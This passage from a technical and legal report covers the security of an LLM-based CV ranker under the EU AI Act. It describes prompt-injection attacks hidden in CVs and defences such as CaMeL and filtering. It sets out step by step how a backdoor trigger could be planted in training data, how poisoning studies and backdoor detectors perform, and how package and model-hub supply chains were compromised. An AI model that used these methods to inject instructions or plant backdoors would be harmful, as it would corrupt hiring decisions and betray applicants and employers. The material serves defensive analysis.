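The tests used different models, tasks and attackers, so comparing rows is less informative than comparing fixed and adaptive attacks within each row. PIGuard, for example, let through 71 per cent of attacks when Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker more computing power and access to the filter's confidence scores. The adaptive attack on Progent was written by hand, so its low success rate is weaker evidence, but the automated attacker built by Ma and colleagues also failed to raise the success rate against Progent on GPT-4o-mini, one of the five models they tested.

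A single job applicant probably lacks the computing power and feedback for an adaptive attack, but a CV-writing service with hundreds of clients would get much more feedback and could sell whatever worked.

Newer models are harder to attack, but how much harder is in dispute. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks carried over from a public contest between human testers now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built a stronger attacker, in which groups of AI agents try injections, compare scores and leave each other notes. It could reliably make even models with good contest results follow planted instructions. Resistance fell as the attacking model became more capable, so a test result can become outdated even if nobody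 changes the product.

Attacks were probably easier in this test because the planted instructions asked for harmless but irrelevant actions, which a model has less reason to refuse, and because the testers switched off Gemini's protections outside the model. But the harmless instructions also make the test more relevant to hiring, because a request to give a candidate a good score doesn't look dangerous either. The open-weight models in the test, the kind the recruitment company builds on, had very little resistance to the attacks.

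Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs*, suggested starting with a simple input filter, refining it, and, if filtering failed, retraining the model as a costlier but more robust solution. The MetaSecAlign result makes retraining look much less secure. One reason, according to *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), is that such training remains brittle when its examples don't cover enough attack strategies.

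These defences can also harm honest applicants. Mu and colleagues added a prompt rule telling the model to reject anyone trying to cheat. It lowered attack success by 10.1 percentage points but raised false rejections by 12.5 points. Training the model to point out foreign instructions worked somewhat better, lowering attack success by 15.4 points and raising false rejections by 10.4 points. If 10 of 1,000 CVs were manipulated and the 12.5-point increase applied to all 990 honest applicants, the prompt rule would stop about one attack and wrongly reject about 124 more honest applicants. A provider could hardly justify that under Article 9, where harm to applicants counts as a risk.

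General-purpose filters have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues ran three of them on 10,000 CVs, of which 100 were manipulated. Two caught 5 and 7 per cent of the manipulated CVs. The third caught 87 per cent, but it flagged more than 9,000 of the 10,000 CVs. A low attack success rate doesn't show that a filter works, because, as *Semantic Overlays* (2026) notes, a detector that blocks everything has a rate of zero.

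Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, reports much better results from putting the CV inside a marked block, or fence, and telling the model never to follow instructions found there. The test used a simulated screener programmed to obey only text outside the fence, so the fence was bound to work. The fence alone stopped every attack in a set of 104 synthetic documents, while filters alone let 16.7 per cent through. Real models don't follow such a rule reliably, and Spotlighting, which also depends on marking text, failed against more than 95 per cent of adaptive attacks.

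### Designs that limit what a CV can trigger

Some researchers now focus on limiting what an attack can do instead of trying to make the model recognise it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) starts from the principle that once a language model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the best-known design of this type. Suppose a recruiter asks the system to summarise all applications and send the summary to a colleague. CaMeL would handle the request in three steps:

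1. A privileged model sees the recruiter's request but none of the CVs. It writes a short program that fetches the applications, has them summarised and sends the result to the colleague.
2. A quarantined model reads the CVs and writes the summary. It has no access to email or other tools.
3. A separate interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from and can block actions that break a security policy, such as sending private data to an outsider.

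An instruction hidden in a CV might spoil the summary. But however cleverly it is worded, it can't add another email to the program, because the privileged model never reads it.

The protection can fail when several such systems work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested almost exactly this task with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One fetched the applicant data, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. As a result, an instruction planted in the database made the messaging agent send the applicants' data to an outside address as well. This flaw would not have appeared in a file with a security report for each component. Passing instructions and data through separate channels fixed it.

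In tests with five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0 per cent with separate channels. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for nearly all of the 12.9 per cent, and no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection. The tests also used a fixed set of attacks. CaMeL's design is therefore stronger evidence for it than the test results, which add only a little.

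Such designs make a system less useful. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected system. On a set of industrial tasks, however, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Progent cut the share of office tasks completed under attack from 56.3 to 28.5 per cent, even though no attack on those tasks had succeeded without it. Progent also needed about 15 times as many calls to the model.

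The bigger problem for the CV ranker is that its central task can't follow the principle, because the score that decides who gets an interview has to depend on the CV. CaMeL can stop a CV from sending emails or deleting a rival's application, but the quarantined model still produces the score, and a hidden instruction can still raise it. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this type of manipulation a data-flow attack. Security policies can stop private data from leaving the system, but no policy can detect that a score has been inflated.

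### Defences around the ranker

The company can still arrange the rest of the product so that a false score does little damage.

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access it needs. The ranker's model needs one CV and the job requirements, not the email account, the other applications or the power to reject anyone. If the company scores each CV separately, an instruction hidden in one can't lower the other applicants' scores. An applicant can then manipulate only her own score, though she may still take an interview from somebody better. The company also can no longer have the model compare two candidates side by side.

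This restriction matters more if the company later turns the ranker into an agent that writes to applicants and books interviews, because an attacker can do more with a tool that acts without asking a person. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act's requirements of accuracy, consistency and robustness fit such systems poorly.

Input checks work well when they look for concealment and don't try to judge what the text means. Zhang and colleagues built detectors that look for tiny fonts and text in the background colour, or compare the text a machine extracts with what a person would see on the page. These catch skills hidden in a CV as well as hidden instructions. The cheaper detector flagged about 13 CVs in every 1,000, and about 86 per cent of those were manipulated. A recruiter could read all 13. Automatic rejection would be harder to defend, because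 a false alarm may come from a watermark or a decorative template.

The number of manipulated CVs that these detectors miss is less certain. The researchers checked 100 of the 61,151 CVs that both detectors had passed and found no manipulation, but with a sample that small, up to about 3 per cent of the passed CVs could still be manipulated. That would be some 1,800 CVs, more than the detectors found. The researchers' comparison with general-purpose filters also favours their method, because it used only manipulated CVs that both of their detectors had already caught.

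The company could go further and score only the text visible on the page, whether or not a detector flags the CV. An attacker would then have to write the manipulation where people can read it. Similarly, every attack that escaped detection in Barach's test was visible. But extracting the text by converting the page to an image and reading the words back can introduce errors, and unusual fonts or layouts might put honest applicants at a disadvantage.

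Human review can catch what remains, but only if the reviewer reads the CV itself. A recruiter who reads the visible CV of everyone on the shortlist will notice a candidate with none of the required experience, but one who sees a score of 95 first may look for reasons to agree with it. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to help the people who oversee a system stay aware of this tendency, called automation bias. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) turns this duty into practical questions for providers, such as whether more than one person reviews each case and what happens when they disagree. The company could hide the score until the recruiter has recorded a first impression. If the recruiter removes a cheat from a shortlist of ten, the company should also interview the candidate ranked eleventh, who would otherwise still lose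 out.

The last defence is a fallback, a simpler method that takes over when the main one looks unreliable. The ranker could switch to a fixed rule that counts how many of the job's stated requirements a CV meets, or send the CV to a recruiter without a score. Article 15(4) mentions such redundancy as a way to make systems robust against faults, but a provider can also use it against attacks. Punzi and colleagues classify the sentence on redundancy as not legally binding, since the Act says only that providers "may" use such solutions.

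A simple fallback rule can't follow hidden instructions, but hidden keywords can easily fool it, so it should also read only visible text. An attacker could also trigger the fallback on purpose, for example by submitting hundreds of suspicious CVs on the last day of applications. Recruiters may then have to choose between reading them all and trusting a cruder ranking. The provider should therefore also test the fallback under attack and tell employers how many cases they may have to handle by hand.

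### Resisting an attack or limiting its harm

For classifiers, "resilient" can mean that the model itself resists manipulated inputs, as long as the provider states the type and size of the changes it resists, which can be measured reasonably well. For language models that read documents from untrusted sources, nobody has shown that a model can reliably resist an attacker who keeps adapting. A provider that promised this would be relying on test results that a stronger attacker may soon overturn. For now, the resilience of these systems has to come mainly from the system around the model.

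Article 15(5) leaves room for this, because it requires the system to be resilient and lists detecting, responding to and controlling for attacks alongside preventing them. But it also covers attempts to alter a system's outputs. The output is still sound if a check removes an inflated score before the shortlist reaches the employer, but if a recruiter discovers the problem only during the interview, the attack has already changed the output and the review has only limited the harm. No official guidance explains whether limiting the harm is enough, so the company has good reason to put its checks before the shortlist.

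The evidence favours AI-specific controls against manipulated inputs, provided that they apply to the whole system. The most dependable defences, least privilege and the separation of data from commands, come from ordinary security, as supporters of general product security can fairly point out, but a company is unlikely to apply them to the text of a CV unless it has first recognised that the text could contain commands. Testing is still necessary, and it should include an adaptive attacker and a count of the honest applicants affected. A low attack success rate shouldn't be enough to pass, because it may last only until someone builds a better attacker. The company would do better to make a claim about its design, such as that no CV can affect another applicant's score and that hidden text never reaches the model. Testers can try to disprove such a claim, and it doesn't depend on which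 phrases attackers use.

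## Whether poisoned training data can be found

Checking incoming CVs does not change what the ranker's model has already learned. The headings in prEN 18282 on detecting data poisoning and testing resistance to it rest on the assumption that a provider can find poison either in the data or in the finished model. If neither search works, the recruitment company could carry out both, record that it found nothing and still sell a ranker that somebody else can control.

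### Two aims, two mechanisms

If an attacker supplies a share ε of the training examples, the average loss that training tries to reduce becomes:

(1 − ε) × loss on clean examples + ε × loss on poisoned examples

Some attackers only want to make the model worse. They supply examples that conflict with the clean ones, such as strong applications marked "rejected", and the model learns something between the two. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this damage in language models using perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Perplexity on clean text rose by roughly C·ε^a, where C and a depend on the model's size and training time.

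One simple reason to expect a to be 2 is that a model's loss curve is flat at its best setting for clean data, so shifting the parameters by an amount proportional to ε raises the loss only in proportion to ε². A tenth of the poison would then do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues suspect is due to rare but informative examples. Whatever the exponent, the damage depends on the attacker's share of the data and shows up in tests on clean inputs.

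A backdoor works differently. In the recruitment tool, an attacker could plant one like this:

1. He chooses a trigger, such as the name of an invented certificate, and the behaviour it should cause, a high score.
2. He adds past applications that mention the certificate, including weak ones, and marks each of them "hired".
3. During training, the model learns to treat the certificate as decisive. No honest applicant has it, so no clean example contradicts this, however many clean examples there are.
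4. After release, anyone who puts the certificate on a CV gets the high score.

An ordinary accuracy test misses the backdoor. If the company tests the ranker on 2,000 CVs and none of them mentions the certificate, a poisoned ranker can score as well as a clean one. A careless test can even raise the poisoned ranker's score. If the company sets aside a random tenth of its past applications for testing, about a tenth of the planted ones will be among them, and the ranker's "hired" predictions for those will be counted as correct.

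### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. If this were true, large models would be protected, because even 0.1 per cent of their data is more text than most attackers could plant.

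The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of text was 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

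The attack worked on models of every size tested when the training data contained 250 poisoned documents, which made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text for the largest models. It failed with 100 documents. By the end of training with 250, the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already meant noticeably worse text. The models wrote normally without the trigger.

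The recruitment company does not train models from scratch, so the study's fine-tuning experiments are closer to its situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The company therefore can't count on new customers' data to dilute planted records. Souly and colleagues also cite an earlier attack in which 100 poisoned examples made a model treat chosen phrases as negative. In hiring, such a phrase could be the name of a university.

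The study did not test models above 13 billion parameters, or whether a backdoor planted in a raw model survives the later training that turns it into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safety rules.

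### What the 2026 studies add

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour and did include the later training. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the text used to train three models, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that type commands on a computer. The trigger, a file path containing a certain company's name, was meant to make the agent issue a command to download and run the attacker's program. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 per cent of test requests. The rate was 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion. On general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent and the clean one 58.3, so a tester could not have detected the backdoor from these scores.

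Later training on clean data is therefore not guaranteed to remove a backdoor. But this attack used about 500,000 documents, not 250. With a rarer trigger, a row of unusual punctuation marks, the success rate fell from 20 per cent with that many documents to 1.4 per cent with 2,500, each measured in a single training run. A very small share of the data, such as 250 documents, can be enough for a simple backdoor, but that number isn't a threshold for backdoors in general.

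An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated someone posting comments on web pages. Comment sections appeared on 3.4 per cent of pages, text extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of the pages with those comments passed the quality filters. Together, these figures imply that an attempt on a given page has about a 0.13 per cent chance of success, so planting 250 documents would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated commenting.

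They also trained models on comments that favoured one brand over another. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, the comments shifted preferences by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. In the smallest models, 7.4 of 18.6 points remained. Larger models lost more of the poison's effect, whereas Hu and colleagues found stronger backdoors in larger models. The results may differ because fine-tuning on ordinary conversations changes a general preference but rarely affects a backdoor, which stays inactive without its trigger. Both studies used models much smaller than today's leading ones, so it is unclear which pattern holds for those.

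### Looking in the data

The recruitment company bought its base model and cannot see the model's original training data. But it has the past applications it used for fine-tuning, so it can use more defences there.

| Defence | What it requires | Can the buyer of a pre-trained model use it on that model? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded origin and hashes | The data, and records made when it arrived | No |
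| Access control | Control over where the data is stored | No |
| Outlier and duplicate filtering | The data | No |
| Trusted reference set | Examples that somebody has verified | Only to test the model's behaviour |
| Trigger search | The model's files, or at least the ability to query it | Yes |
| Retraining from a clean copy | Clean data and a clean starting model | No, only to redo its own fine-tuning |

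Some datasets list web addresses instead of storing the content. In an older attack on such datasets, an attacker who gains control of some of the addresses can change what trainers later download. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that this could poison 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a large image dataset, for about 60 dollars. Trainers could detect the switch if the dataset's creators had published a hash of each original file, because a hash is a short code computed from the file's contents and changes when they do.

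A hash check doesn't reveal that an application was already false when the company received it. The records of origin that the company keeps for Article 10 are more useful, because once it finds one planted application, it can trace every other record from the same account. Access control limits who can plant or change records. Neither origin records nor access control detects poisoned data, so neither has a detection rate.

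Filters can screen training data for poisoned text, but the evidence that they work is weak. The filters that Graf and colleagues tested passed 5.5 per cent of pages with planted comments and 7.2 per cent of pages with natural ones, so they barely distinguished between the two. Removing duplicate documents made no difference. Hu and colleagues found that ordinary prose stating a false rule was far more effective as poison than sample conversations demonstrating it, and such prose contains little that a filter would flag as unusual.

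A filter also has to catch nearly every poisoned document. If 250 are enough, an attacker can get that many past a filter that catches 90 per cent by planting 2,500, and past one that catches 99 per cent by planting 25,000. On the open web, planting more may only mean running a program for longer. In an employer's database, 2,500 extra applications are much easier to notice, so filtering is more useful for the employer's own data than for the base model's training data.

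A trusted reference set could consist of 500 applications whose outcomes the company has confirmed with the employers. If accuracy on this set drops after one customer's records are added to the training data, the company has reason to examine those records. This check can detect poisoning meant to make the model less accurate, but it misses a backdoor unless the set happens to contain the backdoor's trigger.

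### Looking in the finished model

The US intelligence research agency IARPA funded a multi-year programme, TrojAI, on finding backdoors in trained models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the tester has reference models for comparison. Trigger search looks for an input that activates the backdoor. It was arguably more successful, but it needs much more computation. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token triggers.

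In one round of the programme, the four best detectors perfectly separated clean language models from poisoned ones whose triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was close to random guessing. Performance fell only slightly in a similar comparison on question-answering models, so less reliable backdoors are not always hard to find. An attacker who can try many times may still find such a backdoor useful.

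Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that narrows the search for a backdoor's trigger. It prompts the model with markers from its chat format, which tends to make a poisoned model repeat parts of its poisoned training data, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then checks which recurring fragments capture the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. Microsoft reports a low false-positive rate on models of up to 14 billion parameters, but the scanner works best when the trigger causes a fixed response.

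Triggers defined by meaning are harder to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that misbehaved when a user sounded obsessed with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. This experiment tested the idea that poisoned models leak their training data, but it did not test Microsoft's full scanner.

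A detector can also fail once attackers know how it works. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines only the model's parameters, and it found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker adapted to the method, it found no part of the trigger in any of 16 backdoors.

A customer who can only send queries to a model has even less information for detecting a backdoor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested feeding a model's outputs back to it as inputs. This revealed the trigger in 10 of 142 rounds with a Qwen model and in none of 200 rounds with a Gemma model.

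Finding a working trigger may not lead back to the poisoned records. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), the search mostly returned garbled strings that worked almost as well as the real triggers but did not resemble them. The recruitment company could not use such a string to find the poisoned records among its past applications. The string might not prove an attack either, because TrojAI also found "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that a model develops by learning a false shortcut from clean data. The company should fix these too, since an applicant can exploit them in the same way.

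Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker must commit to the poison before defenders inspect the data and the model. This is a fair point for a provider that keeps its training data and can search it again with newer methods, but the buyer of a pre-trained model can search only the model.

If a search finds poisoning, the model is difficult to repair. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, because current techniques can reduce the threat but cannot show that nothing remains. Retraining from a clean copy is safer. If the poison came from past applications, the company can fine-tune the original base model again without the suspect records. If it came with the base model, the company has no clean copy and needs a different model.

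### Systems that learn from their users

If a system keeps learning after release, attackers can poison it through the feedback it learns from. For example, if the ranker learns from recruiters clicking "good match" or "bad match", anyone with a recruiter's account can supply training labels. Reese and colleagues describe a test model that learned from people's preferences between answers. The attackers reversed some of those preferences, which taught the model to give harmful answers after a trigger. The model refused a request for help with robbing a bank, but agreed enthusiastically when the trigger was added.

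Such an attack falls under Article 15(5), but it can also start a feedback loop of the kind that Article 15(4) covers. Suppose 200 applicants mention sailing as a hobby, the ranker normally shortlists 10 per cent of them, and employers hire one in five people on the shortlist, or four in total. If planted records raise the shortlisting rate to 30 per cent, and sailing has nothing to do with ability, employers will hire about 12. These 12 hires are genuine, and in the next round of training they make sailing look three times as promising as before.

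If the company then deletes the planted records, the 12 genuine hires remain in the data, and the model will still learn the false pattern from them. The company has to treat every outcome that the poisoned ranker influenced as suspect, so it needs to know which version of the model ranked each applicant. It could also ask employers to consider a few randomly chosen applicants from outside the shortlist. Their outcomes would show how applicants do when the ranker has not selected them, which helps correct ordinary bias as well as poisoning.

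The duty to limit feedback loops clearly applies to a ranker that updates itself every night. It is less clear whether the duty applies to one that the company retrains by hand every few months, but the risk of a loop is the same.

The broader definition of data poisoning in prEN 18282 also covers data used at inference or retrieval, such as documents that a system looks up before it answers. The ranker might retrieve profiles of past successful employees to compare with a CV. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports an attack on such systems that succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with five planted documents per question. Scanning the model would not detect this attack, because it leaves the parameters unchanged. The repair is easier, though, since the false answers should stop once somebody deletes the planted documents. The Act's general cybersecurity duty would cover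 this attack.

### What the recruitment company can reasonably do

An applicant controls her application but not its outcome, which may be the company's best protection. She can send a hundred CVs that mention an invented certificate, but the model will learn to favour the certificate only if someone marks those CVs "hired". The company should therefore protect the outcome field first. Besides logging every change, it can require individual accounts and check a sample of reported hires against another source, such as an employer's payroll confirmation. These are ordinary security measures that a file under the Cyber Resilience Act could also contain.

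With a small dataset, the company can also check whether applications containing a particular phrase led to more hires than expected. This would be much harder with a web-sized dataset. Suppose the company has 50,000 past applications and 5 per cent led to a hire. If the invented certificate appears in 100 applications, the company would expect five hires, so it would stand out if all 100 led to a hire.

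Poisoned records are harder to detect when the attacker uses a common phrase. If 1,000 genuine applicants mentioned sailing and 50 were hired, adding 100 planted hires raises the hiring rate from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent (150 in 1,100). That is still high, but a relevant qualification could produce the same rate, so a person has to read the phrases with the highest rates and decide which are plausible reasons for hiring someone. The company can then add the doubtful phrases to a fixed set of CVs and see whether the scores jump.

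The company can also measure how well its checks work by attacking a copy of its own data. It could plant 10, 30, 100 and 300 false records with a trigger it has chosen, and fine-tune a test model on each version. If the backdoor starts to work at 100 records and the checks reliably detect 30, the company has some margin against that type of attack. If the checks detect nothing below 300, it has a problem to fix before release. An authority could understand and repeat this test, though the result covers only the kinds of trigger that the testers thought of. The test would fit under the draft standard's heading on poisoning resistance testing. The company should score its models on applications from customers whose data it did not use for training, so that planted records from one customer do not appear in both the training and test data.

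For each training run, the company should document where each batch of records came from, who could change it, the hash of the exact data used, which checks were run and the results. It should also keep the data itself for as long as the law allows, because it can't retrain a model from a hash. Data protection law limits how long it may keep applicants' personal data, so it will have to delete some clean copies.

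A small provider can do all this, but it covers only the fine-tuning data. For the base model, the company can run a trigger scanner on the model files and record the tool, its version and the result. It should also state that it could not inspect the original training data. If the scan finds no backdoors, the company can report that, but no available test can show that the model has none.

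## Checking models, datasets and software from outside suppliers

Scanning the base model for triggers helps only if the company later runs the file it scanned. Someone could replace or alter the ranker's parts at the model hub, in the package index, during the build or on a rented server, if the company uses one. Article 15(5) mentions training data and pre-trained components used in training, but not software packages, build tools or hosting. The draft standard prEN 18282 also leaves ordinary software and infrastructure out of scope. A company could therefore address everything the Article and the draft standard cover and still install a malicious package.

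### Whether Article 15 covers a malicious package

Article 15 probably covers supply chain security even where prEN 18282 doesn't. The general duty in paragraph 5 applies to the whole system, and the EU AI Act's *Recital 76 Cybersecurity appropriate to the risks* mentions attacks through a system's "digital assets or the underlying ICT infrastructure".

Paragraph 5 is harder to apply to theft, because it protects a system's use, outputs and performance, and malware that only copies passwords changes none of these. The recital also mentions attacks that compromise a system's security properties, but a recital can't extend the article. On a strict reading, stealing the ranker's database password affects nothing that paragraph 5 protects until the thief uses it to change a score. A provider can't rely on this distinction, because the thief could use the password at any time.

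The phrase "used in training" causes a similar problem. The recruitment company fine-tunes its base model, so it clearly uses the model in training. If a competitor ran the same model unchanged, with only written instructions on how to score, a backdoor in that model would not literally be model poisoning. A court would be unlikely to exempt the competitor, since the list is open-ended and the applicants would suffer the same harm.

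The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) deals with packages more directly than the AI Act does. It requires a list of the product's components that covers at least the top-level dependencies, the packages the product uses directly. If employers install the ranker, both laws apply, and the same evidence about packages can support compliance with both.

| Component | Does Article 15(5) name it? | Does prEN 18282 cover it? | Does the CRA cover it if employers install the ranker? |
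|---|---|---|---|
| Base model that the company fine-tunes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of the product |
| Downloaded model used unchanged | Not literally | Probably | Yes, as part of the product |
| Training data | Yes | Yes | Only through the risk assessment |
| Software package | No, but the general duty applies | No | Yes |
| Build tool | No, but the general duty applies | No | Indirectly, since it is not part of the product |
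| Standard model rented from another company | Not literally | Probably | Perhaps not |

If recruiters use the ranker through a browser, the CRA probably doesn't apply, and of the two laws, only the AI Act, through Article 15, requires the company to secure its packages. General product security law is therefore a good basis for checking packages in installed products, but it may not apply to hosted ones.

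### From the model hub to the running service

The company gets its base model from a hub, a website where anyone can publish models. Hugging Face is the best-known hub. An attacker can publish a copy under a similar name, or take over the real publisher's account and replace the weights (the model's trained parameters). Nobody can spot the change by reading the weights, because there are several billion of them.

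A model's file format also affects how safe it is to load. Many older models come as pickle files, Python's general format for saving objects, and loading one can run code that its author put inside. The safetensors format holds only the model's weights and a short description of them, so loading it does not run code from the file.

But a repository also contains settings and sometimes program code. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three vulnerabilities in a Hugging Face software library that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

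Some file formats for model weights also include a chat template, a small script that arranges the text of each prompt. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes a November 2026 scan of 3.27 million public repositories. The scan found five malicious models in one such format, GGUF, with 2,428 downloads in total. The attackers had used the templates to change how the models behaved. In the ranker, an altered template could add an instruction to every prompt without changing the weights.

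Fine-tuning often produces an adapter, a small file of extra parameters that the software loads on top of the base model. The adapter needs its own checks, because swapping it changes the system's outputs while the base model's file still passes every check.

A malicious dataset can compromise the software that processes it, even if no model is ever trained on it. *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the July 2026 intrusion into part of Hugging Face's production systems began with a malicious dataset in the data-processing pipeline. The recruitment company should be equally careful when it opens database exports from employers.

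Most of the ranker's software packages depend on other packages. Unless the company specifies exact versions, each installation may fetch the newest versions, so two builds on the same day can contain different code.

If the company rents a model and sends it CVs over the internet, it has no model file to check. The supplier can update the model under the same name, so an applicant who would have scored 61 on Monday may score 58 on Tuesday. Such a change is usually not an attack, so it concerns the duty to perform consistently in paragraph 1 more than the cybersecurity duty in paragraph 5. The company can ask for a fixed version and score the same set of CVs every day to detect a general shift in scores. This test would not detect a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of those CVs.

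### Three compromises in 2026

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets software call many language models through a single interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two altered versions to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the added code searched for passwords, cloud access keys and other secrets and sent them to an outside server. The maintainers believe the attack started with Trivy, a security scanner they used in their build process. The attackers apparently bypassed that process and uploaded the packages directly, so anyone checking LiteLLM's public source code would not have found the added code.

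A mistake by the attackers helped expose the attack. Their malware kept starting new processes until the machine crashed, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*. The company FutureSearch (2026) was the first to report the problem to PyPI. Without the mistake, the malware might have gone unnoticed for longer.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) records more than 119,000 downloads of the two LiteLLM versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. LiteLLM's maintainers put the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because PyPI measured the time from upload to quarantine on its own system.

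At LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, there would have been roughly 258,000 installs in that time. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50 per cent of installs fetched the latest version automatically. The number of affected organisations is smaller than the number of downloads, since automated builds can install the same package many times a day. Some victims may have had LiteLLM only because another package installed it.

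On 30 April attackers used the publisher's account for PyTorch Lightning, a package for training models, to release two malicious versions. The code collected developers' credentials and published further infected packages, according to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published*. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Four weeks earlier, PyPI had warned about this cycle, in which stolen credentials can help attackers alter more packages. Malware in a training package is especially dangerous because the package runs where the recruitment company keeps applicants' records and produces the ranker's weights.

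In the third case, the security company HiddenLayer found malware on 7 May in a fake model repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed the repository. heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* puts the figure above 240,000 and adds that most of the repository's 667 likes came from automated accounts. Downloading the files did not infect a computer unless the user also ran a script, so the true number of victims is probably much lower than either figure. The case still shows that popularity on a hub is poor evidence of safety.

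### Hashes, pinned versions and waiting periods

The simplest check is to record a hash of every file when the company approves it and compare the file against that hash before each use. A match shows that the file has not changed since approval, but not that it was safe when approved. If a company had approved the fake Privacy Filter, the file would still have passed this check.

The company should keep its own list of hashes, and its own copy of the model, somewhere the hub's staff and intruders can't reach. An intruder who could replace a model on a hub might also replace the hash displayed next to it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the July intruder had tampered with public models or datasets.

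For packages, the equivalent is a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package, including indirect dependencies. PyPI points out that a list of version numbers alone is not enough. LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the software with everything it needs, was unaffected because the maintainers had pinned its dependencies.

Pinning doesn't protect a company on the day it updates a package. For this, PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that refuses versions released in the last, say, three days. That would have blocked the malicious versions of LiteLLM and of Telnyx, another package that attackers altered in the same campaign. The malicious Telnyx versions were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

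A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so the company needs a way to let those through. The cooldown works partly because other people install new versions first and notice the damage. If everyone waited three days, detection would depend more on the researchers who scan new uploads.

### Signatures and build attestations

A signature adds the publisher's identity to the hash. The publisher computes the hash H(f) of a file f and combines it with a private key to produce a signature s:

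s = Sign(private key, H(f))

Anyone with the matching public key can check that s belongs to that file and that key. A large model consists of many files, so the publisher can sign a list of their hashes. If someone changes even one weight, the check fails.

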